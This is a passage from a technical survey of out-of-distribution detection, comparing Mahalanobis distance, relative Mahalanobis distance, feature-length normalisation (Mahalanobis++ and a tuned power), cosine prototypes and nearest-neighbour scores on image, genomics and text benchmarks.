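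However, the subtraction can remove useful signal along with noise, so RMD can only detect an unusual value in a direction along which the known classes differ. Suppose all the known classes share a mean in some direction, and the OOD inputs lie five standard deviations from it. The distance to the class and the distance to the background both rise by 25, so the RMD doesn't change.

This can be justified when the OOD inputs are new classes of the same general kind as the training classes. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) relates RMD to a Dirichlet process mixture, a clustering model in which each new point either joins an existing cluster or starts a new one. When the clusters are Gaussian with a tied covariance, the log-odds that a point belongs to an existing cluster equal a score much like RMD (with the sign reversed)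 minus a threshold. In some regimes the two scores are almost perfectly correlated. On this reading, the background Gaussian is a guess about where members of an unseen class would fall, which is sensible for a new species in a collection of animals but poor for a blank image or a broken sensor.

### Tests on images, genomes and text

Ren and colleagues tested RMD on near-OOD tasks from three fields. The genomics task has 10 classes of bacteria as ID and 60 others as OOD, and each input is a sequence of 250 DNA letters. In CLINC, the inputs are requests to an assistant, and the detector should flag those that match none of the known intents. The table shows some of their results as AUROC percentages. Softmax confidence isn't available for networks that had not been trained to classify the ID data.

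| Network | ID and OOD data | Mahalanobis distance | RMD | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, trained from scratch | CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 74.91 | 81.01 | 80.14 |
| Wide ResNet, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 88.49 | 89.71 | 89.27 |
| Convolutional network, trained from scratch | Genomics | 53.10 | 68.98 | 66.53 |
| Vision transformer, pretrained only | CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 67.19 | 79.91 | – |
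| BERT, pretrained only | Genomics | 48.46 | 60.36 | – |
| BERT, pretrained only | CLINC | 75.48 | 91.98 | – |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 94.42 | 93.09 | 92.30 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | Genomics | 55.87 | 72.04 | 72.02 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | CLINC | 97.92 | 97.62 | 96.99 |

RMD beat Mahalanobis distance on every task when the network was trained from scratch or only pretrained. The largest gain was on CLINC, with features from BERT, a language model pretrained on general text. RMD beat softmax confidence by only 0.4 to 2.5 points without pretraining, and the two were practically equal on genomics with a fine-tuned BERT-style model that the researchers had pretrained on DNA. Much of RMD's gain over Mahalanobis distance on these tasks therefore only made up for Mahalanobis distance performing worse than softmax confidence, a simpler score.

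The correction can also be used with densities other than Gaussians. Ren and colleagues replaced the Gaussians with normalizing flows, which are neural networks that learn a more flexible density. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the class densities alone gave an AUROC of 76.10%, and dividing by a background density raised it to 78.34%.

In the genomics network, Mahalanobis distance became worse at detecting unfamiliar sequences as classification accuracy improved, a problem that a developer could easily miss. After 50,000 training steps, the network classified 82.20% of test sequences correctly, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 66.19%. By step 500,000, test accuracy had risen to 85.71%, but the AUROC had dropped to 53.10%, barely better than guessing. RMD improved along with accuracy and then levelled off.

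Fine-tuning BERT on genomics gave the same result. Mahalanobis distance peaked early at 77.49% and ended at 55.87%, while RMD ended at 72.04%. Mahalanobis distance could have outperformed RMD with the right checkpoint, but finding that checkpoint requires OOD data, and choosing by accuracy on ID data leads to the wrong one.

### Where the subtraction hurts

Fine-tuning removed most of RMD's advantage outside genomics. On the fine-tuned vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance beat RMD by 1.3 points for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and by 1.05 points for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning deletes features irrelevant to the classes, which leaves less for the background term to cancel. This explanation is consistent with the algebra, but they offer it as a conjecture and didn't test it separately.

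Results on ImageNet are mixed as well. Müller and Hein compared both scores on 44 ImageNet models, averaging FPR95 over two near-OOD and three far-OOD sets. RMD was better on 29 of the models, but the overall averages were nearly the same, at 41.8% for RMD and 42.5% for Mahalanobis distance. RMD did much worse on three ordinary ResNets, raising FPR95 from 49.5% to 62.5% on ResNet50, from 45.9% to 55.6% on ResNet101, and from 44.4% to 51.8% on ResNet152.

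Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, ran a similar comparison on 21 transformer models with the same five OOD sets. RMD lowered the average FPR95 from 40.4% to 38.3%. On NINCO, one of the two near-OOD sets, it lowered FPR95 more, from 46.5% to 42.8%. The largest gains came from models pretrained on large datasets but not fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, for instance, the five-set average fell from 53.2% to 39.8%. But for DINOv2, whose pretraining uses no labels, it rose from 33.8% to 41.4%.

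One large vision transformer in their study shows both effects. RMD lowered its FPR95 on NINCO, a near-OOD set, from 32.2% to 27.2%, but raised it on Textures, a far-OOD set, from 20.5% to 29.9%. The increase on Textures would be expected if photographs of patterns are unusual partly in directions that the ImageNet classes share. However, RMD did not help on both near-OOD sets, as FPR95 rose slightly on SSB-hard, from 60.7% to 62.5%.

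### Which directions carry the signal

A year before RMD appeared, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about where the useful information lies. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, they asked why the detector worked so well when its tied covariance was so implausible. A softmax layer compares features with class weights mostly by angle, so they expected each class to stretch outwards from the origin in its own direction, a pattern that a single covariance can't describe.

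One study took a ResNet with 512 features, trained on CIFAR-10, and ordered the feature directions by variance. A simple classifier using only the first nine directions reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512. With directions 10 to 512 it reached only 20.5%, where guessing would give 10%. The study also defined a partial Mahalanobis distance, which sums the terms for only a chosen set of directions, to test which ones mattered for detection. With house numbers as the out-of-distribution set, the partial distance over directions 10 to 512 had an AUROC of 94.05%, slightly better than the full distance at 93.92%. Over the first nine, it had an AUROC of 88.09%, lower than plain Euclidean distance.

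Kamoi and Kobayashi also tried a marginal Mahalanobis distance, which fits a single Gaussian to all the training data and ignores the classes. It scored 93.92% too, and 93.94% when restricted to directions 10 to 512, which had been nearly useless for classification. They concluded that the detector succeeds because of information the classifier hardly uses, which weakens the softmax derivation as an explanation of why it works.

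Subtracting the marginal distance, as RMD does, improved detection in one paper, even though the other paper found that this distance was sufficient as a detector.

The choice of OOD data explains much of this conflict. House numbers are far-OOD for CIFAR-10, and in Kamoi and Kobayashi's network their features spread more widely than ID features even along directions with very little variance. Small excesses in variance add up across many directions. Suppose the OOD inputs in the 1,000-dimensional example have the usual means but 10% more variance in every direction. Any single direction would give an AUROC of only about 0.515, but the total squared distance would average 1,100 instead of 1,000 and give an AUROC of about 0.93. If the known classes all have the same mean in those directions, RMD cancels the whole excess.

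The marginal distance fails on near-OOD data. Ren and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 52.88%. They also tested partial distances, adding directions in order of decreasing variance. The AUROC peaked at 79.72% with 76 directions and then fell. Leaving out the directions with the most variance made detection worse. RMD scored slightly higher than the peak, at 81.08% in that run, and it doesn't require choosing the number of directions by trying every cut-off on the OOD test images.

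The number of classes may matter too. The means of 10 classes can differ along at most nine independent directions, and those of 100 classes along at most 99. This may help explain why nine directions were enough to classify CIFAR-10, while the informative part of the CIFAR-100 features spanned about 120.

*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found a similar pattern with a different kind of score. Its method splits each feature vector into a part that strongly affects the classifier's output and a part that hardly does. On far-OOD datasets, a cosine-similarity score computed from the first part alone did much worse than one computed from the whole vector.

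If the two kinds of direction hold different information, combining a distance with a softmax-based score should help. Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN to their marginal distance, tuned the combination on images of house numbers and tested it on other images. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC for detecting Tiny ImageNet images rose from 74.1% to 86.3%. The combination also helped in most other tests, but with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC for Tiny ImageNet fell from 85.1% to 70.0%.

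The difference between near-OOD and far-OOD data can't be the whole explanation, because Janiak and colleagues found that the most useful directions varied by backbone even though ImageNet was always the ID data. They ordered the directions from most to least variance and recomputed FPR95 using only the first K, then only the last K. Some backbones came close to their best result with a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the directions. The vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21K did best with mainly the low-variance directions.

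They also measured how much larger each term was, on average, for OOD inputs than for ID inputs. Large gaps in many directions didn't guarantee good detection. A BEiTv2 transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K had larger gaps than one fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K, but detected OOD inputs no better. This can happen because, as in the example with 1,000 features, a difference in means is only useful if it is large compared with the variation in the total.

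The ImageNet-21K vision transformer is also one of the models that gained most from RMD. RMD can help here because it doesn't discard directions simply for having low variance. The signal it keeps along a direction depends on how far apart the classes are compared with their own spread. For example, if the variance within classes along some direction is only 0.01 and the variance of the class means is 0.09, the background variance is 0.10. That is ten times the within-class variance, so RMD keeps most of the signal, just as it did in the example where the variances were 1 and 10.

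Since the useful directions vary so much, any fixed rule for choosing them will probably suit some backbones better than others. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) tested several rules on seven backbones, using each to choose 16 directions per class to supplement a Mahalanobis score. Random directions gave almost no improvement. Directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each feature vector with a few active units, were the best choice for near-OOD detection on only one backbone, but they were never more than 0.93 AUROC points behind the best. The directions of largest variance within each class did about as well on average, but were up to 1.91 points behind the best.

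## Correcting for the length of feature vectors

The same Mahalanobis detector can work well on one network and badly on another that classifies images just as accurately. Müller and Hein compared two transformers, SwinV2-B and ViT-B16-augreg, both pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. ("Augreg" is the second network's training recipe, a tuned mix of data augmentation and regularisation.) SwinV2-B is the better classifier, with 87.1% accuracy against 84.5%. But with NINCO as the OOD set, Mahalanobis distance has an FPR95 of 58.2% on SwinV2-B and only 31.3% on ViT-B16-augreg.

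Müller and Hein link this difference to the length of the feature vectors (the square root of the sum of their squared entries). In many networks, length affects the Mahalanobis score so strongly that OOD inputs with short vectors are mistaken for familiar ones.

### How length drives the score

On SwinV2-B, inputs with long feature vectors consistently got high OOD scores and inputs with short ones got low scores, whether they came from ImageNet or NINCO. Many NINCO images had fairly short vectors, so the detector accepted them.

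Müller and Hein then changed only the length of the OOD feature vectors, multiplying each by a factor α and leaving the ID vectors unchanged. At α = 2, the detector rejected every OOD image. At about α = 0.5, it accepted all of them, and it continued to do so down to α = 0, where every OOD feature vector is zero.

A made-up example shows how a vector of zeros can look familiar. Take the earlier class with 1,000 Gaussian features, whose members have an average squared distance of 1,000. A threshold that accepts 95% of them lies near 1,075. Suppose that the squared distance from the class mean to the zero vector is 200, and that an OOD input has a squared distance of 1,200. If its deviation from the mean is at right angles to the mean itself (after whitening), multiplying its vector by α changes the squared distance to

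(1 − α)² · 200 + α² · 1,200.

Doubling the vector raises the squared distance to 5,000, and halving it lowers the squared distance to 350, well inside the threshold. At α = 0 the squared distance is 200, far below that of almost any real member of the class, because in 1,000 dimensions hardly any members lie close to their class mean. The detector still accepts this vector because it only rejects inputs that are too far away.

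Using vector length itself as a score, with short vectors treated as suspect, wouldn't work in general. Müller and Hein found that, across a range of models, noise images tended to have shorter vectors than ImageNet images, but NINCO images often had longer ones.

### Checking the Gaussian fit

If the features really were Gaussian, their lengths would hardly vary. Let λᵢ be the variance of a class along the i-th eigenvector of its covariance matrix, and μᵢ the coordinate of the class mean along it. The squared length of a feature vector then has

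mean = Σ (λᵢ + μᵢ²) and variance = Σ (2λᵢ² + 4μᵢ²λᵢ).

By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the squared length differs from its mean by ε or more is at most its variance divided by ε². If the features' variance is spread over many directions, the squared length's mean grows in proportion to the number of features, but its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. For example, with 1,024 features (as in SwinV2-B), each with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared length has a mean of 1,024 and a standard deviation of 45. The length is then about 32, and 95% of vectors have lengths between 30.6 and 33.4. A vector half or twice as long as usual would almost never occur.

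Lengths vary more when a few directions hold most of the variance, so a wide range of lengths doesn't by itself rule out a Gaussian. To account for this, Müller and Hein drew random vectors from the Gaussians they had fitted to each class and compared histograms of their lengths with those of the real training features. On SwinV2-B, the real lengths varied far more than the simulated ones, and the histograms had long tails. The average length also differed between classes by more than the fit predicted.

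Another check is the quantile-quantile plot. To make one, we subtract its class mean from each training vector, take the coordinates along one direction, and divide them by their standard deviation. We then sort the results and plot them against the values a standard Gaussian would have at the same ranks. Gaussian data give a straight diagonal line. In a standard Gaussian, one value in a thousand exceeds about 3.1, so if one in a thousand of the plotted values exceeds 5, the line bends upwards at the upper end. Müller and Hein plotted three directions for several networks. SwinV2-B and DeiT3, another transformer, had much heavier tails than a Gaussian, while ViT-B16-augreg stayed close to the diagonal.

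They present the heavy tails as evidence that the individual classes aren't Gaussian. But the plots pool all the classes, and a mixture of Gaussians with different variances also has heavy tails. The plots show that the detector's model fits badly, but not whether this is because the classes aren't Gaussian or only because their spreads differ.

For that reason it helps to measure the spreads directly, which Müller and Hein do with a class-variance deviation. First whiten the features with the tied covariance, so that the pooled variance is 1 in every direction. Then take the variance of one class along a random direction, subtract 1, and square the result. The deviation is the average of this square over all directions and all classes. For a class with covariance Σ_c, the average over directions has the exact formula

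(2 tr(A²) + tr(A)²) / (d(d + 2)), with A = Σ^(−1/2) (Σ_c − Σ) Σ^(−1/2),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and d is the number of features.

A class with 1.5 times the pooled variance in every direction contributes 0.5² = 0.25 to the deviation. SwinV2-B has a deviation of 0.26, so the variance of a class typically differs from the pooled variance by about half. ViT-B16-augreg has a deviation of 0.05, or a typical difference of 22%. Sampling error explains very little of either figure, because identical Gaussian classes with about 1,200 training images each would give a deviation of only about 0.002.

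All these checks need nothing but ID training data, so a developer can run them before seeing any OOD input.

### Mahalanobis++

The correction that Müller and Hein propose, Mahalanobis++, discards the length and keeps only the direction of each feature vector.

1. Divide every training vector z by its length, giving z/‖z‖.
2. Compute the class means and the tied covariance again from the normalised vectors.
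3. Divide each new vector by its own length, and score it by its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest of the new class means.

Normalising only the new vectors wouldn't work, because the detector would then compare vectors of length one with means and variances measured on the original scale. The class means computed from normalised vectors don't need to have length one, because the average of unit vectors that point in different directions is always shorter than one.

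Normalisation can bring the spreads of different classes closer together. Suppose two equally large classes have vectors of length 10 and 40, and that in each of 1,000 directions at right angles to the class mean, the standard deviation is 1% of the length. The variances are 0.01 and 0.16, so the tied variance estimate is 0.085. Over these directions, the squared Mahalanobis distances average 118 for the first class and 1,882 for the second. An OOD vector of length 10 that lies twice as far from the first class's mean in these directions as that class's members usually do has a squared distance of 471, well below any threshold that accepts most of the second class. After normalisation, both classes have a variance of 0.0001 in each direction. The squared distances then average 1,000 for both classes, while the OOD vector's is 4,000.

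On SwinV2-B, normalisation lowered the class-variance deviation from 0.26 to 0.12 and brought the quantile plots closer to the diagonal. Müller and Hein also looked at the ImageNet test images that the detector wrongly rejects when set to accept 95% of them. If the covariance fitted every class equally well, these rejections would be spread evenly over the 1,000 classes. They came from 634 classes before normalisation and 728 afterwards.

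### Results on 44 networks

Müller and Hein tested the detector with and without normalisation on 44 ImageNet networks, changing nothing else, and used the two near-OOD and three far-OOD sets described earlier. Mean FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and 41 of the 44 networks improved. More than a point of this gain comes from one contrastively trained ResNet50, on which the original detector failed almost completely. The other 43 networks still improved by about 6.6 points on average.

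Mean FPR95 fell more on near-OOD sets (from 62.5% to 52.9%) than on far-OOD sets (from 29.1% to 23.0%). On NINCO, the set checked by hand for ImageNet objects, FPR95 fell from 53.8% to 42.9%.

The table shows FPR95 and the class-variance deviation before and after normalisation for eight networks that were pretrained on a larger dataset and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K.

| Network | Class-variance deviation | FPR95, mean of five sets (%) | FPR95, NINCO (%) |
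|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 → 0.12 | 41.6 → 26.7 | 58.2 → 31.3 |
| DeiT3-B16 | 0.24 → 0.15 | 39.8 → 32.5 | 52.5 → 38.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 → 0.18 | 25.0 → 21.0 | 30.3 → 22.4 |
| EVA02-B14 | 0.21 → 0.14 | 25.5 → 21.0 | 31.7 → 23.8 |
| ViT-B16-CLIP | 0.17 → 0.08 | 43.2 → 28.1 | 57.2 → 35.8 |
| ViT-B16-augreg2 | 0.14 → 0.07 | 54.2 → 38.2 | 69.8 → 45.9 |
| ViT-B16-miil | 0.12 → 0.09 | 47.1 → 30.4 | 56.2 → 35.4 |
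| ViT-B16-augreg | 0.05 → 0.05 | 25.7 → 28.3 | 31.3 → 35.7 |

The deviation identifies the one network in the table that normalisation doesn't help, but it doesn't reliably predict how much the others gain. ViT-B16-miil started with a fairly low deviation and still gained 16.7 points on the five sets, while ConvNeXtV2-B started at 0.23 and gained only 4. The deviation is also a poor predictor of how well the original detector worked, since ConvNeXtV2-B already had one of the lowest error rates.

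Normalisation also helps RMD, but by less. It lowered RMD's mean FPR95 from 41.8% to 38.9% and improved results on 39 of the 44 networks. RMD is therefore slightly better than Mahalanobis distance without normalisation, but clearly worse when both are normalised. Nearly all of that gap comes from far-OOD inputs, where normalised RMD has a mean FPR95 of 29.3%, compared with 23.0% for Mahalanobis++. On the near-OOD sets the two are almost equal, at 53.3% and 52.9%.

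The correction also works on smaller images. On eight CIFAR-100 networks, mean FPR95 fell from 52.5% to 44.1%, and every network improved.

### Blank images and noise

Besides NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues supplied 17 "unit tests", each consisting of one kind of synthetic image, such as black images, single-colour images or random noise. A detector fails a test if it accepts at least 10% of that test's images at the usual 95% threshold. Mahalanobis distance often failed these tests, even though they look easy. Müller and Hein attribute this to the images' lack of variation, which often produces small activations throughout the network and therefore short feature vectors.

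Normalisation removed every failure on three networks that the paper highlights. Without it, ConvNeXtV2-B failed 5 of the 17 tests, SwinV2-B failed 10, and ViT-B16-CLIP failed 14.

Of the 39 networks with published unit-test results, 35 failed at least one test before normalisation and 20 still did afterwards. A ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet-1K improved from 16 failures to only 15, and a DeiT3-B16 with the same training data got slightly worse, from 14 to 15. Of the 20 networks that still failed a test, 16 were trained only on ImageNet-1K. Short vectors can't fully explain the remaining failures, because all vectors have the same length after normalisation.

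### When normalisation makes detection worse

Normalisation raised mean FPR95 on three of the 44 networks. Two of them are transformers trained with the augreg recipe, ViT-B16-augreg (from 25.7% to 28.3%) and the larger ViT-L16-augreg (from 21.0% to 23.9%). With the original detector, both were among the five best networks.

Their features were already close to what the detector assumes. The lengths varied little and had no visible relation to the Mahalanobis score. Normalisation therefore had almost nothing to correct, but it still discarded any information about an input that the length carried. That may be why detection got worse, though Müller and Hein only show that the Gaussian fit didn't improve.

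These well-behaved features depend on the fine-tuning, not just the architecture. ViT-B16-augreg2 has the same architecture and started from the same ImageNet-21K checkpoint, but its fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K used a different learning rate and different augmentations. This raised accuracy from 84.5% to 85.1%, but it also made feature lengths vary widely, and FPR95 with the original detector was 54.2% instead of 25.7%. Someone who switched to the more accurate network would have more than doubled the share of OOD inputs accepted, and wouldn't have noticed by checking accuracy alone.

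It is better to check the lengths of the feature vectors than to rely on the name of the recipe. The smaller ViT-S16-augreg and ViT-T16-augreg, also pretrained on ImageNet-21K, both improved with normalisation, from 36.7% to 31.7% and from 55.5% to 48.0% respectively.

The third exception is an ordinary ResNet50, whose mean FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. Normalisation lowered FPR95 from 75.5% to 65.4% on near-OOD inputs but raised it from 32.2% to 43.0% on far-OOD inputs. ResNet101 shows the same pattern, but its near-OOD gain was large enough to improve the average. For these networks, whether to normalise depends on which kind of unfamiliar input matters more.

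### Correcting the length only partly

The original detector keeps the length as it is and Mahalanobis++ removes it completely, but there are settings in between. Janiak and colleagues divide each vector by a power of its length:

φ_β(z) = z / ‖z‖^β.

Rescaling keeps each feature vector's direction and changes its length from ‖z‖ to ‖z‖^(1−β). The detector then fits its means and tied covariance to the rescaled vectors. Setting β = 0 gives the original detector, and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. The table shows the effect on two vectors, one of length 10 and one of length 40.

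| β | Length 10 becomes | Length 40 becomes | Second length divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100 | 1,600 | 16 |
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3.16 | 6.32 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.25 |

Only the ratios between the lengths affect the detector, because multiplying all vectors by the same constant changes the distances and the spreads together and leaves the Mahalanobis distances the same. With β = 0.5, a vector that was four times as long as another ends up only twice as long as the other. Negative values of β exaggerate differences in length, and values above 1 make the longest vectors the shortest.

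Janiak and colleagues used the OOD test sets to search for the best β between −2 and 2, and found that it varied widely between networks and between OOD sets. Moderate positive values were often best, but sometimes a larger or even a negative value worked better. A developer who doesn't know what the OOD inputs will look like can't search this way, so the researchers looked for a rule that needs only ID data.

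### Choosing β from the training features

Their rule combines two measurements of the ID features. One is the local intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many independent directions the data fill in the neighbourhood of a point. In an m-dimensional region with evenly spread points, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by 2^m. When m is large, most neighbours therefore lie close to the outer edge. If r₁ to r_k are the distances from a vector to its k nearest neighbours in increasing order, the estimate is

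m = −1 / [average of log(r_j / r_k) over j = 1, ..., k].

The estimate is about 3.5 for four neighbours at distances of 5, 7, 9 and 10, and about 23 for four neighbours at distances of 9, 9.5, 9.8 and 10. Janiak and colleagues use 50 neighbours and average the estimate over the dataset.

The other measurement is the within-class spectral slope, s. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the tied covariance's eigenvalues against their rank, with the largest eigenvalue first. It shows how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next. If s is −0.005, each direction has about 0.5% less variance than the one before it, so with 768 features the last direction would have about 2% of the variance of the first. A steeper slope means the variation within classes is concentrated in fewer directions.

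The choice of β depends on the product P = m|s|. A network with m = 20 and s = −0.005, for example, has P = 0.1. The developer rescales held-out ID training features using a series of β values between −2 and 2, and computes P for each. The developer then averages P at the two ends of the range and selects the β in between whose P differs most from that average. Suppose P is 0.08 at β = −2 and 0.10 at β = 2, and peaks at 0.13 when β = 0.75. The average of the ends is 0.09, so the developer selects 0.75. If the curve is U-shaped, the same rule gives its lowest point. If the curve has no clear turning point, the developer takes the β with the highest P.

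The evidence for P comes partly from comparing different networks. With unscaled features, networks with a lower product tend to have a lower FPR95, and Janiak and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.85 in magnitude. But for most networks the curve has a peak, so the rule usually picks the β with the highest product, which is the opposite of what the comparison between networks suggests. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern across networks needn't determine the best β within one of them, but this also means that the correlation doesn't directly support the rule.

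Janiak and colleagues offer a separate explanation based on how much the scores of ID inputs vary. A squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared ordinary distance from the mean (its size) times a factor that depends on direction (its stretch). In the first example of Mahalanobis distance, with variances of 4 and 0.25, the point (3, 0) has a size of 9 and a stretch of 1/4, while (0, 1.5) has a size of 2.25 and a stretch of 4. If these factors make the ID scores vary widely, the threshold must be high to accept 95% of ID inputs, and more OOD inputs can pass below it. They argue that the dimension and the slope together track this variation as β changes.

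They predicted the variation from the logarithm of the dimension, the slope, and a measure of how far the eigenvalues depart from the fitted line. Although they fitted the weights of these terms separately for each network, the match was moderate at best. The median rank correlation between predicted and actual variation was 0.54, and the correlation differed greatly between networks.

### How much the choice of β gains

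On 12 backbones trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, the mean FPR95 over five OOD sets was 37.2% without normalisation, 36.0% with β = 1, and 35.3% with the selected β. The table shows some individual results.

| Backbone | β = 0 | β = 1 | Selected β |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B16-augreg | 35.7 | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| ViT-L16-augreg | 25.3 | 28.2 | 25.3 |
| ViT-B16-CLIP | 33.5 | 27.8 | 26.4 |
| DeiT3-L16 | 36.6 | 34.2 | 33.4 |
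| EVA02-B14 | 40.8 | 38.2 | 39.5 |
| Mean of all 12 | 37.2 | 36.0 | 35.3 |

The two augreg transformers account for about 70% of the improvement over β = 1. Müller and Hein found that full normalisation does harm on these same checkpoints, and the rule avoids nearly all of that harm. On the other ten backbones, the selected β improved on β = 1 by only about 0.2 points on average. The rule may therefore be useful mainly for identifying networks whose features shouldn't be normalised, and a histogram of the lengths might also identify them with less work.

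The two studies' absolute figures aren't comparable. Müller and Hein measured an FPR95 of 25.7% and an accuracy of 84.5% for ViT-B16-augreg without normalisation, while Janiak and colleagues measured 35.7% and 78.5% for the same checkpoint. Their set-ups must have differed, but full normalisation made this network about three points worse in both studies.

On a larger set of 21 backbones, the selected β gave a mean FPR95 of 37.2%, compared with 37.6% for β = 1 and 40.4% for β = 0. Some backbones did worse with the selected β than with either fixed value. On a large EVA02 transformer, for example, FPR95 was 37.0% with β = 0, 37.8% with β = 1 and 40.2% with the selected β.

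For RMD, the 12-backbone mean fell from 37.2% without normalisation to 36.1% with β = 1 and 35.8% with the selected β. For plain Mahalanobis distance, Janiak and colleagues found that most of the gain over β = 1 was on near-OOD sets, where FPR95 fell from 59.0% to 57.8%, compared with a fall from 20.6% to 20.2% on far-OOD sets. They note that they tested only vision networks with ImageNet as the ID data, and that the rule doesn't find the best β for every OOD set. It can't, because it assigns each network a single β, and the best value may differ between OOD sets.

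## Scoring by nearest neighbours, prototypes and subspaces

Even with normalised vectors, a Mahalanobis detector describes each class by one mean and a spread shared by all classes. Other post-hoc detectors drop part of this model. Some compare the input with the class means alone, some with individual training vectors, and some with the directions in which the training data vary most.

### Cosine similarity to class prototypes

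A prototype is a vector that stands for a class. On a finished network, the simplest choice is the mean μ_c of the class's training vectors. The detector then scores an input by its angle to the closest prototype:

s(z) = 1 − max over c of (zᵀμ_c) / (‖z‖ ‖μ_c‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so a high s marks the input as unfamiliar.

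This score needs no covariance matrix, which helps when there are too few images to estimate one. However, it counts a deviation of a given size the same whether ID inputs often vary that much in that direction or never do. Mahalanobis++ also ignores length but rescales the directions, and Müller and Hein report that it beat cosine similarity in every case they considered.

Some versions pass the cosines through a softmax. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe one called Maximum Concept Matching, designed for CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Its prototypes can be CLIP's vectors for the class names, so it needs no training images of the classes. But the softmax reintroduces an old problem, because an input's score doesn't change if its similarity to every class drops by 0.2.

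### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the class means as well. Their detector works as follows.

1. Divide the feature vector of every training image by its length and store the result.
2. Divide the new input's feature vector by its length.
3. Compute its ordinary distance to every stored vector and sort the distances.
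4. Use the k-th smallest distance, r_k(z), as the OOD score.

The method doesn't use class labels. Because all vectors are scaled to length one, the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their cosine, so the nearest neighbours are the vectors closest in direction. This scaling is essential here too, and it lowered FPR95 by 61 points on one ImageNet network.

The distance r_k roughly measures how much training data lies near the input. The ball of radius r_k around z contains k of the N stored vectors, so the density there is about k/(NV), where V is the ball's volume. A larger r_k therefore means a lower density. Sun and colleagues proved that a threshold on r_k makes the same decisions as the best possible classifier based on this density estimate, provided that OOD inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere the ID density is low. Near-OOD inputs violate that condition because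 they gather close to the known classes.

To justify dropping the Gaussian model, Sun and colleagues applied a standard normality test to the features of each class, and the features failed it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because with hundreds or thousands of images per class, such a test can pick up departures from a Gaussian that are too small to affect the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

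### A class with two clusters

The Gaussian model fails more seriously when a class has separate subgroups. Suppose a class has six training vectors in two dimensions. Three come from images of the animal's side, (7, 2), (8, 2) and (9, 2), and three from images of its face, (2, 7), (2, 8) and (2, 9). The class mean is (5, 5), in the gap between the two clusters. Suppose an OOD input also lands at (5, 5).

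The table compares this input with the first cluster. The second cluster gives the same values by symmetry. For the neighbour distances, k is 2 and each training vector is compared with the other five.

| Vector | Cosine similarity to class mean | Distance to second-nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| (7, 2) | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| (8, 2) | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| (9, 2) | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| (5, 5), OOD | 1.00 | 0.50 |

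The prototype score rates the OOD input as more typical of the class than any real member. Mahalanobis distance on the unscaled vectors gives the same wrong result, because the input lies exactly at the mean, so its distance is zero whatever the covariance. But the nearest-neighbour score easily rejects the input.

Two prototypes would also solve the problem. With one at (8, 2) and the other at (2, 8), the OOD input has a similarity of 0.86 to each, while every class member has a similarity of at least 0.999 to one of them. But someone must find the subgroups and decide how many there are. Some methods instead learn several prototypes per class while training the network.

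### The choice of k and of the stored vectors

The nearest-neighbour score works in this example only if k is small enough. With k = 3, each training vector has only two other vectors in its cluster, so its third neighbour lies in the other cluster, at a distance of about 1.0. The OOD input's third neighbour is only 0.53 away, so the detector ranks the OOD input as more familiar than every member of the class.

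A very small k has the opposite weakness. With k = 1, a single mislabelled or strange training image is enough to make the inputs around it look familiar.

Sun and colleagues tried values of k, the number of nearest neighbours, from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. The ImageNet value is close to the number of training images in each class. If a class had only 100 images, at least 900 of each member's 1,000 nearest neighbours would come from other classes, so the detector could reject ordinary members of that class.

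Even when k is smaller than the number of images in every class, sparsely sampled classes get higher scores. If two classes have the same shape in an m-dimensional region but one has a tenth as many images, its neighbour distances are about 10^(1/m) times as large. This factor is 3.2 in two dimensions but only 1.12 in twenty.

An obvious correction is to compare the density around an input with the density around its neighbours, as the older local outlier factor method does. In Sun and colleagues' test on one CIFAR-10 network, this did much worse than the plain neighbour distance, with an FPR95 of 40.1% against 11.1%. But CIFAR-10's classes are all the same size, so the test provides little evidence about datasets with rare classes.

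Storing fewer vectors has little effect on detection performance. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the ImageNet training vectors and reduced k from 1,000 to 10, FPR95 on a ResNet-50 was 54.3%, compared with 54.7% for the full set. Random sampling keeps the class proportions, but it leaves about 12 vectors for a typical ImageNet class and perhaps none for a rare one.

### Loss of contrast in high dimensions

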